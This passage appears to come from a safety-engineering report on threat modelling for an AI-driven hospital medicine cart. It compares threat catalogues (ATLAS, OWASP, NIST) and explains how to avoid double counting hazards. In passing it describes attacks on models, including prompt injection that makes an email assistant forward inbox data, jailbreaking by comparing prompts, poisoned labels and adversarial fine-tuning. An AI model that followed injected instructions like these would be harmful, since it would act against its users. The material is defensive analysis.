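The students were usually right about the threats they reported, but they missed about two thirds of those that existed. The teams' results varied widely. In the first two years, one team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer didn't find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues concluded that the students didn't realise how much they had missed.

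The students were already using a catalogue, so this result doesn't show that one would have done better. Two of the researchers decided which items in STRIDE's threat trees applied to the system, and counted every applicable item that a team didn't mention as a miss. A low recall therefore means the teams overlooked items on a list they had in front of them. The gaps were worst for denial of service, where the tree has 20 end points, and the researchers' impression was that the number of threats overwhelmed the students. An analyst using all of ATLAS might be overwhelmed too.

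The scoring also counted a threat as correct only if it corresponded to an item in the trees, so a realistic threat missing from them would have counted as an error. The study can therefore measure how thoroughly people use STRIDE's list, but not how much the list leaves out.

### Do catalogues help people find threats?

*The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of air traffic professionals, whose work is closer to the cart's because mistakes can kill people. Labunets's doctoral thesis gives the details, along with a related experiment on students. Everyone applied the same risk assessment method to a remote air traffic control tower, where staff guide aircraft using camera images instead of looking out of a window.

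Some participants had a European air traffic catalogue with 32 threats, and others had a general German catalogue with 621. Independent industry experts used a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) to rate the threats and controls that each participant or pair identified.

| Group | Mean mark for threats | Mean mark for controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 students in pairs, air traffic catalogue | 3.33 | 3.27 |
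| 8 students in pairs, general catalogue | 3.08 | 3.58 |
| 6 professionals without security experience, either catalogue | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 professionals with security experience, no catalogue | 2.80 | 2.80 |

The assessors expected more of the professionals, so their marks aren't comparable with the students'.

The experiment doesn't fully support De Gramatica and colleagues' conclusion that non-experts with catalogues produced results of the same quality as security experts without them. The difference between 2.5 and 2.8 wasn't statistically significant, but with 11 people even a large difference could fail to be. Labunets tested whether the two groups were equivalent, which she defined as within 0.7 of a mark, and couldn't establish that they were (p = 0.15 for threats and 0.12 for controls). The experiment also can't show that the catalogues helped the non-experts, because all of the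 non-experts had one.

The result for security experts is clearer. The four with a catalogue got significantly better marks than the five without one (p = 0.02 for threats and 0.03 for controls). Nine people is a very small sample, but the finding makes sense because experts can quickly recognise a relevant entry that they might otherwise have forgotten.

The size of the catalogue had no clear effect on the students' marks, but they found the air traffic catalogue more useful, and non-experts in general worried about finding their way around. For the cart's team, this is a weak argument for starting with an OWASP top ten instead of ATLAS, but not a reason to expect better results from the shorter list alone.

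One assessor's comment matters more for safety than any of the averages. According to this assessor, only one of the 15 professionals who assessed the security of a control tower identified a threat specific to air traffic, the loss of separation between aircraft. The assessor rated that professional's work excellent for this reason. In hazard analysis, loss of separation is a hazard, and probably the first one an air traffic safety engineer would write down.

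### Do these results apply to AI systems?

The exact figures probably don't apply to machine learning systems. The students analysed ordinary software, which, as Mauri and Damiani point out, has no training data for an attacker to corrupt. A team that used the same threat trees on the cart could find every threat in them and still miss poisoned labels.

STRIDE's model of an attack may also fit AI poorly. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that STRIDE assumes software always responds to the same input in the same way, whereas the output of generative AI varies. The cart's dispatcher might ignore a malicious message nine times and act on it the tenth. The piece adds that prompt injection exploits a language model's intended ability to follow instructions in text, so there may be no flaw to repair. These are good reasons to test the dispatcher many times and to put a badge reader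 on the drawer. The diagram is still useful, because an analyst can use it to ask who can put text into the flow of ward messages.

The findings about how people perform are more likely to carry over. People miss items on long lists whatever the subject, and they probably miss more when the attacks are unfamiliar.

An experiment with ThreatFinderAI offers a partial check, because it involved an AI platform for sharing medical data and training models on it. Four experts first identified 44 threats by hand. Seven people with no security background then used the tool to analyse the same platform, and the experts judged the results. Four of the seven found all the relevant threats, a far better result than the students achieved with STRIDE.

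Von der Assen and colleagues attribute this to knowledge of AI, but one of the four participants was a pharmacist with little or none. The tool may explain more of the result. Its graph contains 96 threats, including all 44 from the experts, so participants had to recognise threats rather than think of them. If none of the other 52 applied, they also had to reject more than half of the graph's threats. The researchers don't report how many irrelevant threats people kept, and nobody attempted the task without the tool. The experts had also compiled their threats from industry reports and academic papers, so some agreement with a tool built from similar reports was likely.

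### Assets first or catalogue first?

The team could list the cart's assets and possible failures first and then check the list against the catalogue, or it could start from the catalogue and look for the assets that each attack affects.

A team has most reason to start with the catalogue when none of its members knows much about attacks on AI, since their own list of failures may contain only accidents. In interviews that Labunets analysed, one air traffic expert wanted a comprehensive catalogue that people could start from and add other threats to. Non-experts in the experiments also found catalogues useful as a starting point. A catalogue is also quicker to start using, since it needs no diagram.

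The main argument for starting with assets is that the team learns early which failures could hurt someone. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in industry, one that considers risk from the start and one that leaves it until the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether attacks were feasible. Those who left it until last found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. Both groups found high-priority threats at a similar rate, so the first group's advantage may come partly from working longer. The study didn't compare assets with catalogues, but a team that starts from a catalogue resembles the second group because it collects threats before it knows which ones matter.

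De Gramatica and colleagues found that security experts valued a catalogue mostly as a source of common terms and as a checklist to make sure they had forgotten nothing. Once the team has drawn its assets in a tool such as ThreatFinderAI, searching the catalogue takes almost no extra work, although someone still has to review the results.

For a safety analysis, starting with assets and failures seems better, because missing a hazard is a worse mistake than missing one of its causes. The cart's bumper switch, for example, protects against an attack with a printed pattern even if nobody has thought of that attack. But if no one on the team knows about attacks on AI, the team should invite someone who does, or at least read one of the OWASP lists before the meeting.

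The catalogue can also reveal assets missing from the team's list. Suppose the team listed the training images and labels but forgot that the manufacturer built the camera model on a free model from the internet. None of their questions about failures would cover that free model. An ATLAS entry about tainted public models could prompt someone to ask whether the cart uses a public model, and the team could then analyse it for accidents as well as attacks.

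## Which hazards do the catalogues miss?

A team can work through every entry in a threat catalogue and still miss many of the ways the cart could hurt someone, because of how MITRE, NIST and OWASP choose their entries. Apart from a few on OWASP's LLM list, the entries require an attacker, and they usually describe attacks that someone has already carried out or published.

The gaps fall into five groups:

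| Gap | Example on the cart | Hazard | Why no entry leads to it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without an attacker | Low sun on a polished floor hides a person from the camera | H1 | Nobody acts against the cart | Tests in different light; records of past incidents |
| Components that each work as specified | The camera model confirms a person too late for the cart to stop at a blind corner | H1 | Nothing is broken and nobody attacks | STPA; tests of the whole cart |
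| Misuse or misunderstanding by staff | A nurse thinks a green light means that the medicine is right for the patient | H2 | The nurse means well | Interviews and observation on the wards |
| Ordinary cyberattack | Someone logs in with a technician's stolen password and raises the speed limit | H1 | The attack doesn't involve a model | MITRE ATT&CK; the hospital's IT staff |
| Undocumented attack | A malicious program corrupts the memory that holds the camera model | H1 | Nobody has published the attack, or the catalogue's editors haven't added it | New research; red team exercises |

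### When nobody attacks

Sun glare could hide a person from the camera on any clear winter afternoon, while a visitor with a printed pattern might never come. An analyst who starts from an evasion entry will probably record the printed pattern, the rarer cause, and choose controls for it. For example, training the camera model on images of printed patterns might not help it detect people in glare.

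A model can also lose accuracy gradually as the world around it changes. For example, the hospital might buy wheelchairs with an unfamiliar shape or replace its lighting. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, by Hernan Huwyler, puts this loss of accuracy in a category called drift. Huwyler argues that ATLAS largely excludes such failures, although they often carry higher operational risks than attacks.

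Some hazards arise even when every component works as specified. Suppose the camera model reports a person only after detecting them in three images in a row, so that the cart doesn't stop for shadows. At five images per second, this takes up to 0.6 seconds. At one metre per second, the cart travels up to 0.6 metres in that time and another 0.7 metres while braking, for a total of up to 1.3 metres. If someone steps out from a blind corner one metre ahead, the cart reaches them before it stops, even though the camera model and brakes meet their specifications and the cart is within its speed limit.

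A HAZOP team might miss this too, because no flow deviates from the design intent. STPA is more likely to find it, since STPA analysts ask in which contexts a brake command would come too late. The Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way.

Staff can also cause harm while using a cart that works perfectly. If a drawer shows a green light when it unlocks, a new nurse might think the light means someone has checked the medicine. If the nurse then doesn't compare the name on the packet with the patient's, a pharmacist's loading mistake reaches the patient. Porters might stack clean linen on top of the cart, which adds weight and lengthens its stopping distance. Nurses and porters know about habits like these, but security teams seldom invite them to threat modelling sessions.

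### Attacks on the equipment around the model

Someone who steals a technician's password can make the cart dangerous without knowing anything about machine learning. ATLAS includes some ordinary techniques like this, such as using valid accounts, but MITRE records most of them in ATT&CK. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends combining the two catalogues when planning a test attack. Testers take the steps that involve the model from ATLAS and the other steps, such as abusing a password or staying in the network unnoticed, from ATT&CK.

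An analyst can't rely on links between the catalogues to find the relevant ATT&CK techniques. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) examines 333 techniques and reports that MITRE publishes cross-references to ATLAS for only 33. The researchers matched the others to ATLAS themselves, at the level of tactics, and label these matches as inferences. They also assigned all 333 to at least one of five places where an attacker could reach AI in a hospital. A hospital that checked only the cross-referenced techniques would therefore miss nine tenths of the techniques the researchers considered relevant.

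Flaws in the software that runs a model are also mostly ordinary. For *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues searched about 850 public machine learning code repositories and found known vulnerabilities in 86 of them. Denial of service was the most common of the 35 types they found, with 951 occurrences. Other frequent types included poor input checking and memory-handling errors. Pillow, a widely used image-processing library, was the source of flaws in 11 repositories. If the cart's camera software used a vulnerable version of Pillow, a malformed image might crash the software, and the drive controller would stop receiving detections.

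These counts are a poor guide to how often real products have such flaws, because the repository with the most vulnerabilities was a collection of programming tutorials, not software that would run on a cart. But the counts do show where to look. An analyst can list the software libraries on the cart and search the CVE database for each one, as the SAMD tool does for medical devices.

### Are many AI attacks missing from ATLAS?

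In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) compared MITRE's ATLAS with the AI Incident Database, research papers and code repositories to find attacks on machine learning that ATLAS had missed. Foundjem and colleagues, including Tidjon and Khomh, later repeated the exercise with 93 attack scenarios, taking 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the incident database and 55 from papers. To find the attacks in papers, software agents built on a language model searched academic databases, found 4,820 articles and analysed a random sample of 300.

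Foundjem and colleagues report 26 scenarios that ATLAS didn't document, 12 from incidents and 14 from papers. They conclude that ATLAS has a substantial gap, but their results suggest a smaller one, because they describe all 26 scenarios using what appear to be existing ATLAS techniques, such as Craft Adversarial Data and Evade ML Model. An analyst who went through the techniques would already have had an entry to consider for each scenario. ATLAS lacked case studies of these attacks, which the researchers suggest adding.

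The comparison was also narrower than the size of the search suggests. Of the papers in their sample, Foundjem and colleagues counted only the 14 they had chosen by hand as starting points. One of the 14 introduced a defence, and another a method for training image generators. The copy of ATLAS they used had 52 techniques, while version 5.0.0, from the same year, had 66.

Their summary names three threats as examples of what ATLAS lacks. All three have at least a general counterpart in a table of ATLAS techniques that researchers at Japan's AI Safety Institute included in *Securing AI Systems*:

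| Threat reported as missing | ATLAS technique in the Japanese guide |
|---|---|
| Stealing commercial language models through their answers | Extract ML Model |
| Leaks of training data that a model has memorised | LLM Data Leakage |
| Using a model's own comparisons between prompts to find one that defeats its safeguards | LLM Jailbreak |

The match is weakest for the last threat. The jailbreak entry covers the result, but an analyst who read it might not think of an attacker who repeatedly asks the dispatcher which of two messages is more acceptable. Limiting the number of messages would help against this attacker but not against one who already had a message that worked.

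In the most important of the 12 incidents for safety, Foundjem and colleagues record the attacker's goal as "human life" but classify the impact as Cost Harvesting, the ATLAS technique for running up a victim's computing bills. They use ATLAS's External Harms technique for a different incident, so someone who searched their results by technique for cases of physical harm could easily miss this one.

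### Five attacks without an ATLAS entry

The Japanese guide makes a stronger case that ATLAS lacked some techniques. It sorts attacks on AI into eleven major types and finds no counterpart in ATLAS for five attacks. It also looks for counterparts in the NIST taxonomy.

| Attack | What the attacker does | NIST entry that the guide matches to it | Possible effect on the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Works out a private fact about someone in the training data | Reconstruction | None of the three hazards |
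| Property inference | Works out a general fact about the training data | Property Inference | Reveals that few images show wheelchair users, which helps someone plan an evasion attack |
| Prompt stealing | Works out a prompt from the model's output | Data Extraction | Helps someone write a more convincing prompt injection |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further so that it behaves harmfully | None | The dispatcher unlocks drawers for the wrong people (H2) |
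| Rowhammer | Corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells | Model Extraction | The camera model stops detecting people (H1) |

Only adversarial fine-tuning and Rowhammer lead directly to one of the cart's hazards. Property inference and prompt stealing would help an attacker carry out other attacks. If the manufacturer counted a leak of patients' data as a loss, attribute inference would also matter.

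Using a second catalogue closes part of the gap, since NIST has an entry for every attack the guide found missing from ATLAS except adversarial fine-tuning. ATLAS in turn covers code injection, in which an attacker hides malicious code in a model file. The guide matched two ATLAS techniques to this attack but found no NIST counterpart.

However, a matching entry doesn't always lead to the same hazard. The guide matches Rowhammer to NIST's entry for model extraction. An analyst who followed that match would record the attack as model theft and could overlook that corrupted memory might stop the camera model from detecting people.

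The June 2025 guide uses older ATLAS names such as "Extract ML Model", which MITRE has since changed to "Extract AI Model". An analyst should search the current data file before recording any of the five attacks as missing. Searching for an attack's effect as well as its name can help, because an entry about corrupted memory might not contain the word "Rowhammer".

The guide wasn't meant to cover the latest research, so five is probably an underestimate of what ATLAS lacked at the time. Catalogue owners may also deliberately omit some attacks from public catalogues. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) advises the owners of attack databases to consider limiting public access, because detailed entries could help attackers. If MITRE kept an attack private for this reason, the cart's manufacturer couldn't find it by catalogue lookup.

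### What do real incidents show?

Comparing catalogues can't show how much harm comes from causes they all omit. To investigate this, Huwyler classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database received between 30 May and 17 November 2025.

| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| Six other categories, including evasion, poisoning, bias and drift | 9 | 7% |

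Huwyler concludes that misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice, while academics concentrate on novel attacks. Evasion and poisoning take up a large part of the catalogues, but by Huwyler's figures they together account for at most 7% of incidents.

A safety engineer could misunderstand the word "misuse." Huwyler's category covers deepfakes, disinformation, prompt injection and the use of AI tools without an employer's approval. Most of these involve someone who means harm, and in many that person uses the AI to cause harm rather than attacking it. They have little in common with an honest mistake, such as a nurse misreading a green light. The 61% is therefore almost no evidence of how often well-meaning staff cause accidents.

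The figure for unreliable outputs is more useful because Huwyler defines them as false or illogical outputs that occur without outside manipulation. If the classification is right, at least a quarter of the incidents involved no attacker, and an analyst working only from ATLAS would have had no reason to expect them.

Huwyler's classification is open to doubt, though. In describing his method, he gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. In his results, the period is less than six months, misuse is the most common and biases are rare. Both descriptions give a total of 133 incidents, so at least one must be wrong. He also reports that every incident fitted one of his nine categories, but categories this broad would probably fit almost anything.

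The incidents are also a skewed sample for anyone who builds hospital carts. Huwyler suggests that the counts for bias and drift are low because organisations often don't disclose internal failures. Near misses on a ward are probably underreported too. A hospital may not even record that a cart stopped ten centimetres from a patient, whereas a convincing deepfake of a politician makes the news. Accidents could therefore make up much more than a quarter of the incidents with moving machines.

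### Cisco's criticism of ATLAS

Besides its complaints about agents and harmful content, Cisco objects in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of including ones that could emerge. Cisco also says that ATLAS doesn't fully cover attacks that use several kinds of input, such as text and images.

Cisco rates ATLAS and several alternatives on seven dimensions. It gives ATLAS one "yes" (for AI security), two "partial" and four "no" ratings, and gives its own framework seven out of seven. Cisco chose the dimensions itself, and one of them, "unified integration", is its framework's main selling point. The comparison is therefore more useful as a list of points to check than as a score.

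Cisco's "no" for ATLAS's coverage of agents and tools is hard to defend, because MITRE had already added agent techniques. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists prompt injection, the supply chain and attacks that exploit trust between agents among the areas ATLAS covers best, whereas Cisco rated its supply chain coverage only "partial". The two assessments may apply different standards, since a technique can apply to groups of agents without describing how the agents coordinate.

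As Cisco points out, ATLAS relies on documented attacks, which has both advantages and drawbacks. If MITRE accepted speculative entries, analysts might hear of a new attack before anyone used it, but they would also spend time on attacks that nobody can carry out. For a cart that could injure someone, a team can get some of the benefit of speculative entries with less effort by asking a red team to invent attacks on that particular cart.

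Cisco's framework would help only a little in identifying the cart's hazards. It includes an entry for feeding false signals to sensors, which is relevant to the camera. But Cisco organises its technical threats under 19 attacker objectives, so the low sun, the blind corner and the green light don't fit naturally there either. The framework does include hallucinations, which can occur without an attacker, but it lists them under an objective about producing harmful or misleading content.

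### Should a threat catalogue cover accidents?

MITRE could reasonably reply that it never promised to cover accidents, since the first A in ATLAS stands for "Adversarial". NIST openly states that it excludes them. Ee and colleagues describe threat-based approaches as "exclusively focused on adversarial actors" and therefore recommend combining them with two other methods: checking that an organisation carries out all the essential safety and security activities, and planning those activities for each stage of development.

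This reply works for glare, blind corners and confused nurses, because these causes depend so heavily on the particular machine and building that a general list would be either very vague or impossibly long. An analyst who treats ATLAS as a complete list of the cart's hazards is using it for a purpose MITRE didn't intend. The reply also works for most ordinary cyberattacks, because MITRE records them in ATT&CK.

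ATLAS exists to collect ways to attack AI systems, and Rowhammer can damage a model, so ATLAS should include it. Some delay before a new attack appears in a catalogue may be unavoidable, but the cart's manufacturer still has to deal with the consequences of that delay. Controls that work whatever the cause, such as the bumper switch, are the best protection during that time.

### A test for gaps

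A team can check its own hazard log for these gaps with two questions about each hazard:

1. What could cause this without an attacker?
2. What could cause this that isn't in any catalogue the team has used?

Glare would answer both questions, so the team should give a deliberate act as its second answer. Otherwise it could pass the test without looking for any new attacks. For the cart, the answers might be:

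| Hazard | A cause that needs no attacker | A deliberate act that the AI catalogues don't list |
|---|---|---|
| H1: too close to a person | Low sun hides someone from the camera | Someone parks a tall linen trolley at a corner so that people step out unseen |
| H2: wrong medicine or person at an open drawer | A pharmacist loads the wrong drawer | Someone swaps the name labels on two drawers |
| H3: medicine too late | A lift breaks down | Someone wedges a lift door open |

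If the team can't answer the first question, it should check how it worded the hazard. "Evasion attack on the camera model" has no accidental cause because it is a threat, not a hazard. Rewording it as "the cart moves too close to a person" makes the question easy to answer.

Difficulty with the second question more often means that the wrong people are taking part. Engineers who have spent the morning reading ATLAS may think only of attacks on models, while a night porter might quickly suggest the lift door. The team should search its catalogues for each answer, since a cause that seems new may be listed under another name.

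At five minutes per question, the test takes half an hour for the cart's three hazards and under two hours for a log with ten. It can expose controls that work only against the attacks in a catalogue. Finding one unlisted cause per hazard doesn't show how many others exist, though, so the test can't show that the log is complete.

The team finds these by comparing each control with both answers. Checking the camera model's training labels doesn't address low sun or a badly parked trolley. The bumper switch limits the injury in both cases. A lower speed limit at corners could prevent the collision with someone who steps out from behind the trolley, and it would help just as much if a porter had left the trolley there to answer the phone.

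## When does a catalogue entry count the same hazard twice?

Some entries on OWASP's LLM list need no attacker. They cover some of what the other catalogues leave out, but they also make double counting more likely, because the safety team has probably already recorded the same harm. If the cart's dispatcher misreads an ordinary message and opens the wrong drawer, a safety engineer might log a software error while a security analyst logs an OWASP risk.

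### OWASP entries that need no attacker

OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* attributes false output mainly to hallucination, in which a model fills gaps in its training data with plausible inventions. Biased training data and incomplete information can also contribute. In one of the two example scenarios, a company releases a medical chatbot without making sure it is accurate enough, and patients come to harm. OWASP notes that this "did not require a malicious attacker". In the other, attackers find out which software packages coding assistants tend to invent and then publish malicious packages under those names.

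OWASP replaced its Overreliance entry with one called Misinformation. In the earlier entry, *LLM09*, a model's output causes harm "when people or systems trust this information without oversight". The new name shifts the emphasis from the person who believes the output to the output itself, although OWASP still discusses overreliance under Misinformation. On the ward, both entries would describe the same chain of events, in which the dispatcher tells a nurse that a packet is for bed 4, the nurse believes it, and the wrong patient takes the medicine. A team that logged Overreliance and later added Misinformation as a new risk would log this chain twice.

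Excessive Agency depends even less on an attacker. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as a weakness that allows damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The triggers it lists include prompt injection, harmless but badly written prompts, and a poorly performing model.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* also defines its risk broadly. The risk arises when an application "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model. Ward staff could do this by sending long messages during a busy shift, but all six example scenarios involve an attacker, and one is about copying the model. For the cart, this entry therefore covers both a cause of late medicine (H3) and a way to prepare for evasion.

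| Entry | Causes without an attacker | Scenarios with an attacker | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance (earlier edition) | People or systems trust wrong output | 2 | 2 |
| Misinformation (2025) | Hallucination, bias, incomplete information | 1 | 1 |
| Excessive Agency (2025) | Badly written prompts, a weak model | 1 | 0 |
| Unbounded Consumption (2025) | Too many queries from ordinary users | 6 | 0 |

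For Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption, the scenarios are misleading. An analyst who skipped the definitions would file both as attacks.

OWASP published a new edition in August 2026 and, for the first time, checked the community's vote against incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them with enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. It rose from ninth to seventh.

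This suggests that security specialists underrate failures that need no attacker, though some misinformation incidents do involve one, as the invented packages show. Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. Invicti attributes this to good defences, but people may also have filed some injections under the harm they led to, such as a leak.

### A loop that cost $50,000

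Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from a 2026 report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. With no attacker involved, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour. The loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted ongoing business transactions. The article is a second-hand account that doesn't explain what started the loop, and a single case can't show how common such failures are.

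An analyst could file this case under three OWASP entries:

- **Unbounded Consumption**, because of the bill.
- **Excessive Agency**, because the agent could keep spending without anyone's approval.
- **Misinformation**, if a wrong output started the loop.

There was still only one loop and one bill. OWASP recommends rate limits under both Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption, which suggests that the entries overlap. A limit on calls per minute would have reduced the bill whichever entry the analyst chose, but the team shouldn't count it as two safeguards.

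OWASP's 2026 edition describes Unbounded Consumption mainly as attackers triggering expensive computation at little cost to themselves. The accounting agent fits that description poorly, but Invicti reports that the entry now recommends spending caps and circuit breakers for agents, which would work just as well on an accidental loop. A safety engineer should therefore read an entry's recommended controls even when its description seems to be about attacks.

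### Intentional and unintentional failures

Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* is an early attempt to put attacks and accidents in one table. It counts a failure as intentional if an adversary tries to make the system misclassify something, to infer private training data or to steal the algorithm, and as unintentional if the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

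The blind corner from the previous section matches the definition of an unintentional failure exactly, because every component meets its specification and the cart still hits someone. Glare is a worse match, because reporting that a corridor is empty when someone is in it isn't correct in any sense. For a hazard log, "no attacker involved" is a more useful test than Microsoft's wording.

The distinction also works better for causes than for hazards. A tired labeller and a dishonest one can both cause H1, so the team would have to list H1 twice if it marked hazards, rather than causes, as intentional or unintentional.

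Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, takes a similar view of controls. In the announcement of the new edition (OWASP, 2026), he advises security teams to assume that AI will "sometimes fail or be fooled" and to limit what it can reach. A badge reader on the cart's drawers limits that reach, because the drawers stay shut whether the dispatcher made a mistake or followed a visitor's instruction.

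### Four routes to double counting

**Separate safety and security records.** The safety team logs "camera misses a person in glare" and the security team logs "evasion attack on the camera model", each with its own severity and owner. Both are causes of the same hazard, H1. Some methods make this duplication easy. Adach describes SAHARA, a method for road vehicles in which the safety analysis and a STRIDE analysis proceed independently. She also warns that teams working separately with FMVEA, a version of failure mode analysis that includes attacks, may overlook how safety and security affect each other.

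Poisoned labels match entries in ATLAS, both OWASP lists and the NIST taxonomy. An analyst who copies the matching entry from each will record the same hazard, a dishonest labeller, four times.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats, drawn largely from OWASP and MITRE catalogues, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They acknowledge that direct and indirect prompt injection almost always occur together for insurance purposes, and that an AI worm is largely a way for indirect injection to spread. Counting those three as one would reduce the total to 53, and some threats to agents' tools and skills also overlap. The researchers kept the overlapping threats separate so that readers could trace each one back to its catalogue, and because similar threats can fall under different policies. They say the total of 55 partly reflects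 how finely the catalogues divide threats.

The 2026 OWASP edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and gives the version of each, which makes such duplicates easier to find. But a mapping shows only that two entries are related. One broad OWASP risk may correspond to many narrow ATLAS techniques, some of which will need separate rows.

**A catalogue can list a cause and its effect as separate entries.** In the mailbox example in OWASP's entry on Excessive Agency, a malicious email tricks an assistant into searching the user's inbox and forwarding sensitive information to the attacker. The email is a prompt injection, the assistant's unnecessary power to send mail is excessive agency, and the result is sensitive information disclosure, so this one incident involves three of the ten risks on the 2025 list.

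This overlap has probably grown. The 2026 description of Misinformation includes wrong answers that lead a model to take wrong actions, which Excessive Agency also covers. The same edition widens System Prompt Leakage into Hidden Context Exposure, and Invicti explains that OWASP treats such exposure as amplifying other risks. The new Excessive Agency entry also refers to OWASP's separate list for agents, where the analyst can find the same failure again.

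A technique and its sub-technique can count the same hazard twice. If someone plants a false bed number in the dispatcher's memory, the ATLAS technique AI Agent Context Poisoning and its sub-technique for memory both describe that act. These duplicates are the easiest to find because a sub-technique's identifier begins with its parent's. AML.T0024.002, for example, belongs to AML.T0024. An analyst can sort the log by identifier and rate either the parent or its sub-techniques.

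### What duplicates do to the numbers

Suppose the team estimates that the cart will open a drawer in front of the wrong person 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. (All the rates here are invented, and real ones for attacks are very hard to estimate.) A safety engineer enters this as "dispatcher error". A security analyst enters it again under Prompt Injection and a third time under Excessive Agency, copying the rate each time. Anyone who adds up the rows gets

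0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.003 a year,

or about once in 333 years. If the true rate for H1 is 0.002 a year, H2 now looks like the more frequent hazard when it is really half as frequent. The manufacturer might then spend money on drawer locks that would have prevented more injuries if it had gone on brakes.

Adding is correct when each row has only its own share. If ordinary mistakes open the wrong drawer 0.0007 times a year and injections do so 0.0003 times, the total is 0.001. Partial overlaps are harder to notice. The safety engineer's 0.001 might already include injections, in which case adding the analyst's 0.0003 gives 0.0013 and counts the injections twice. The general rule is

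rate of A or B = rate of A + rate of B − rate of events that belong to both.

The team therefore needs to write down what each estimate includes.

Excessive Agency needs different treatment because it is a weakness, not an event. Suppose the dispatcher issues a wrong unlock command 0.01 times a year from all causes, and one in ten of those commands opens a drawer in front of the wrong person. The rate for H2 is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year. Restricting the dispatcher to the drawer for the current delivery would reduce the 0.1. Excessive Agency therefore affects that fraction and has no rate of its own to add.

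Teams that rate hazards as high, medium or low can make the same mistake without doing any arithmetic. A manager who sees three medium risks about drawers and one about collisions will probably worry more about the drawers.

### When splitting hides a hazard

The opposite mistake is to divide one hazard into so many rows that none of them seems to need action. Suppose the manufacturer acts on any hazard with a rate above 0.001 a year, and that H1 has five causes that don't overlap:

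| Record | Cause of H1 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Glare | 0.0003 |
| Safety | Dirty lens | 0.0003 |
| Safety | Posture missing from the training images | 0.0003 |
| Security | Printed pattern | 0.0003 |
| Security | Maliciously altered labels | 0.0003 |
| Both | **Total for H1** | **0.0015** |

Every row is well below the threshold, but the total is 50% above it. If each team adds up only its own rows, the safety team gets 0.0009 and the security team gets 0.0006, so both would still report that H1 needs no action.

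Splitting a hazard into separate rows can hide it, whatever its size. If the hazard's total rate is *R* and the threshold is *T*, dividing it into *n* equal rows puts each row below the threshold when *n* is greater than *R*/*T*. A hazard at ten times the threshold would need only eleven rows. Catalogues make this easier because they provide many ready-made names for the rows.

Splitting a hazard into small pieces is usually a worse mistake for a safety team than listing it more than once, because the team may never discuss the hazard at all. A hazard that appears three times at least gets attention, and someone may notice the repetition while discussing it.

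### One row per hazard

Both mistakes have the same remedy, which is to give each hazard one row and link its causes beneath it. The team can work through the log in four steps:

1. Group the rows that lead to the same unsafe state of the whole system, and keep one hazard row for each group.
2. Move attacks, accidents and catalogue entries beneath that row as causes.
3. Merge causes that describe the same event, and keep all their catalogue identifiers on the merged line.
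4. Estimate the rate and severity once, for the hazard as a whole.

The third step requires judgement. Two causes should stay separate if they need different controls, if they have different owners, or if different evidence would change the team's estimate of each. A check against a trusted sample helps control both honest labelling mistakes and deliberate mislabelling. But clearer instructions would reduce only the honest mistakes, and the labelling company's past error rate is of little use in estimating the chance of sabotage, so these should be two causes under one hazard. The four catalogue entries for the dishonest labeller, however, should be one cause with four identifiers.

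For H2, the causes might look like this:

| Cause | Catalogue entry | Control specific to this cause | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher misreads an ordinary message | Misinformation | Better training on ward messages | Software lead | Error rate in tests |
| A visitor types an instruction at a terminal | Prompt Injection | Staff login | Hospital IT manager | Access records |
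| A nurse pastes text with a hidden instruction | Prompt Injection | Filter for pasted text | Software lead | Red team tests |
| A pharmacist loads the wrong drawer | None found | Barcode check at loading | Pharmacy manager | Records of loading errors |

Prompt Injection appears twice because a staff login would stop the visitor but not the nurse. Excessive Agency goes in a note on the hazard row, "the dispatcher can unlock every drawer", rather than among the causes, because it makes the first three causes worse. The badge reader also belongs on the hazard row because it helps against several causes. It wouldn't help with the pharmacist's mistake, because the right nurse would open the right drawer and find the wrong medicine.

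Enabling steps such as model extraction have no rate of their own. If a copied model makes an evasion attack more likely, the team should raise its estimate of the evasion rate.

### Testing the Hazard and Threat Ontology

An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. Adach's Hazard and Threat Ontology combines a safety ontology with a security one and has 17 concepts and 49 relations. Six concepts come only from safety, and six, such as "attacker" and "countermeasure", come only from security. The other five are shared, and these could prevent double counting.

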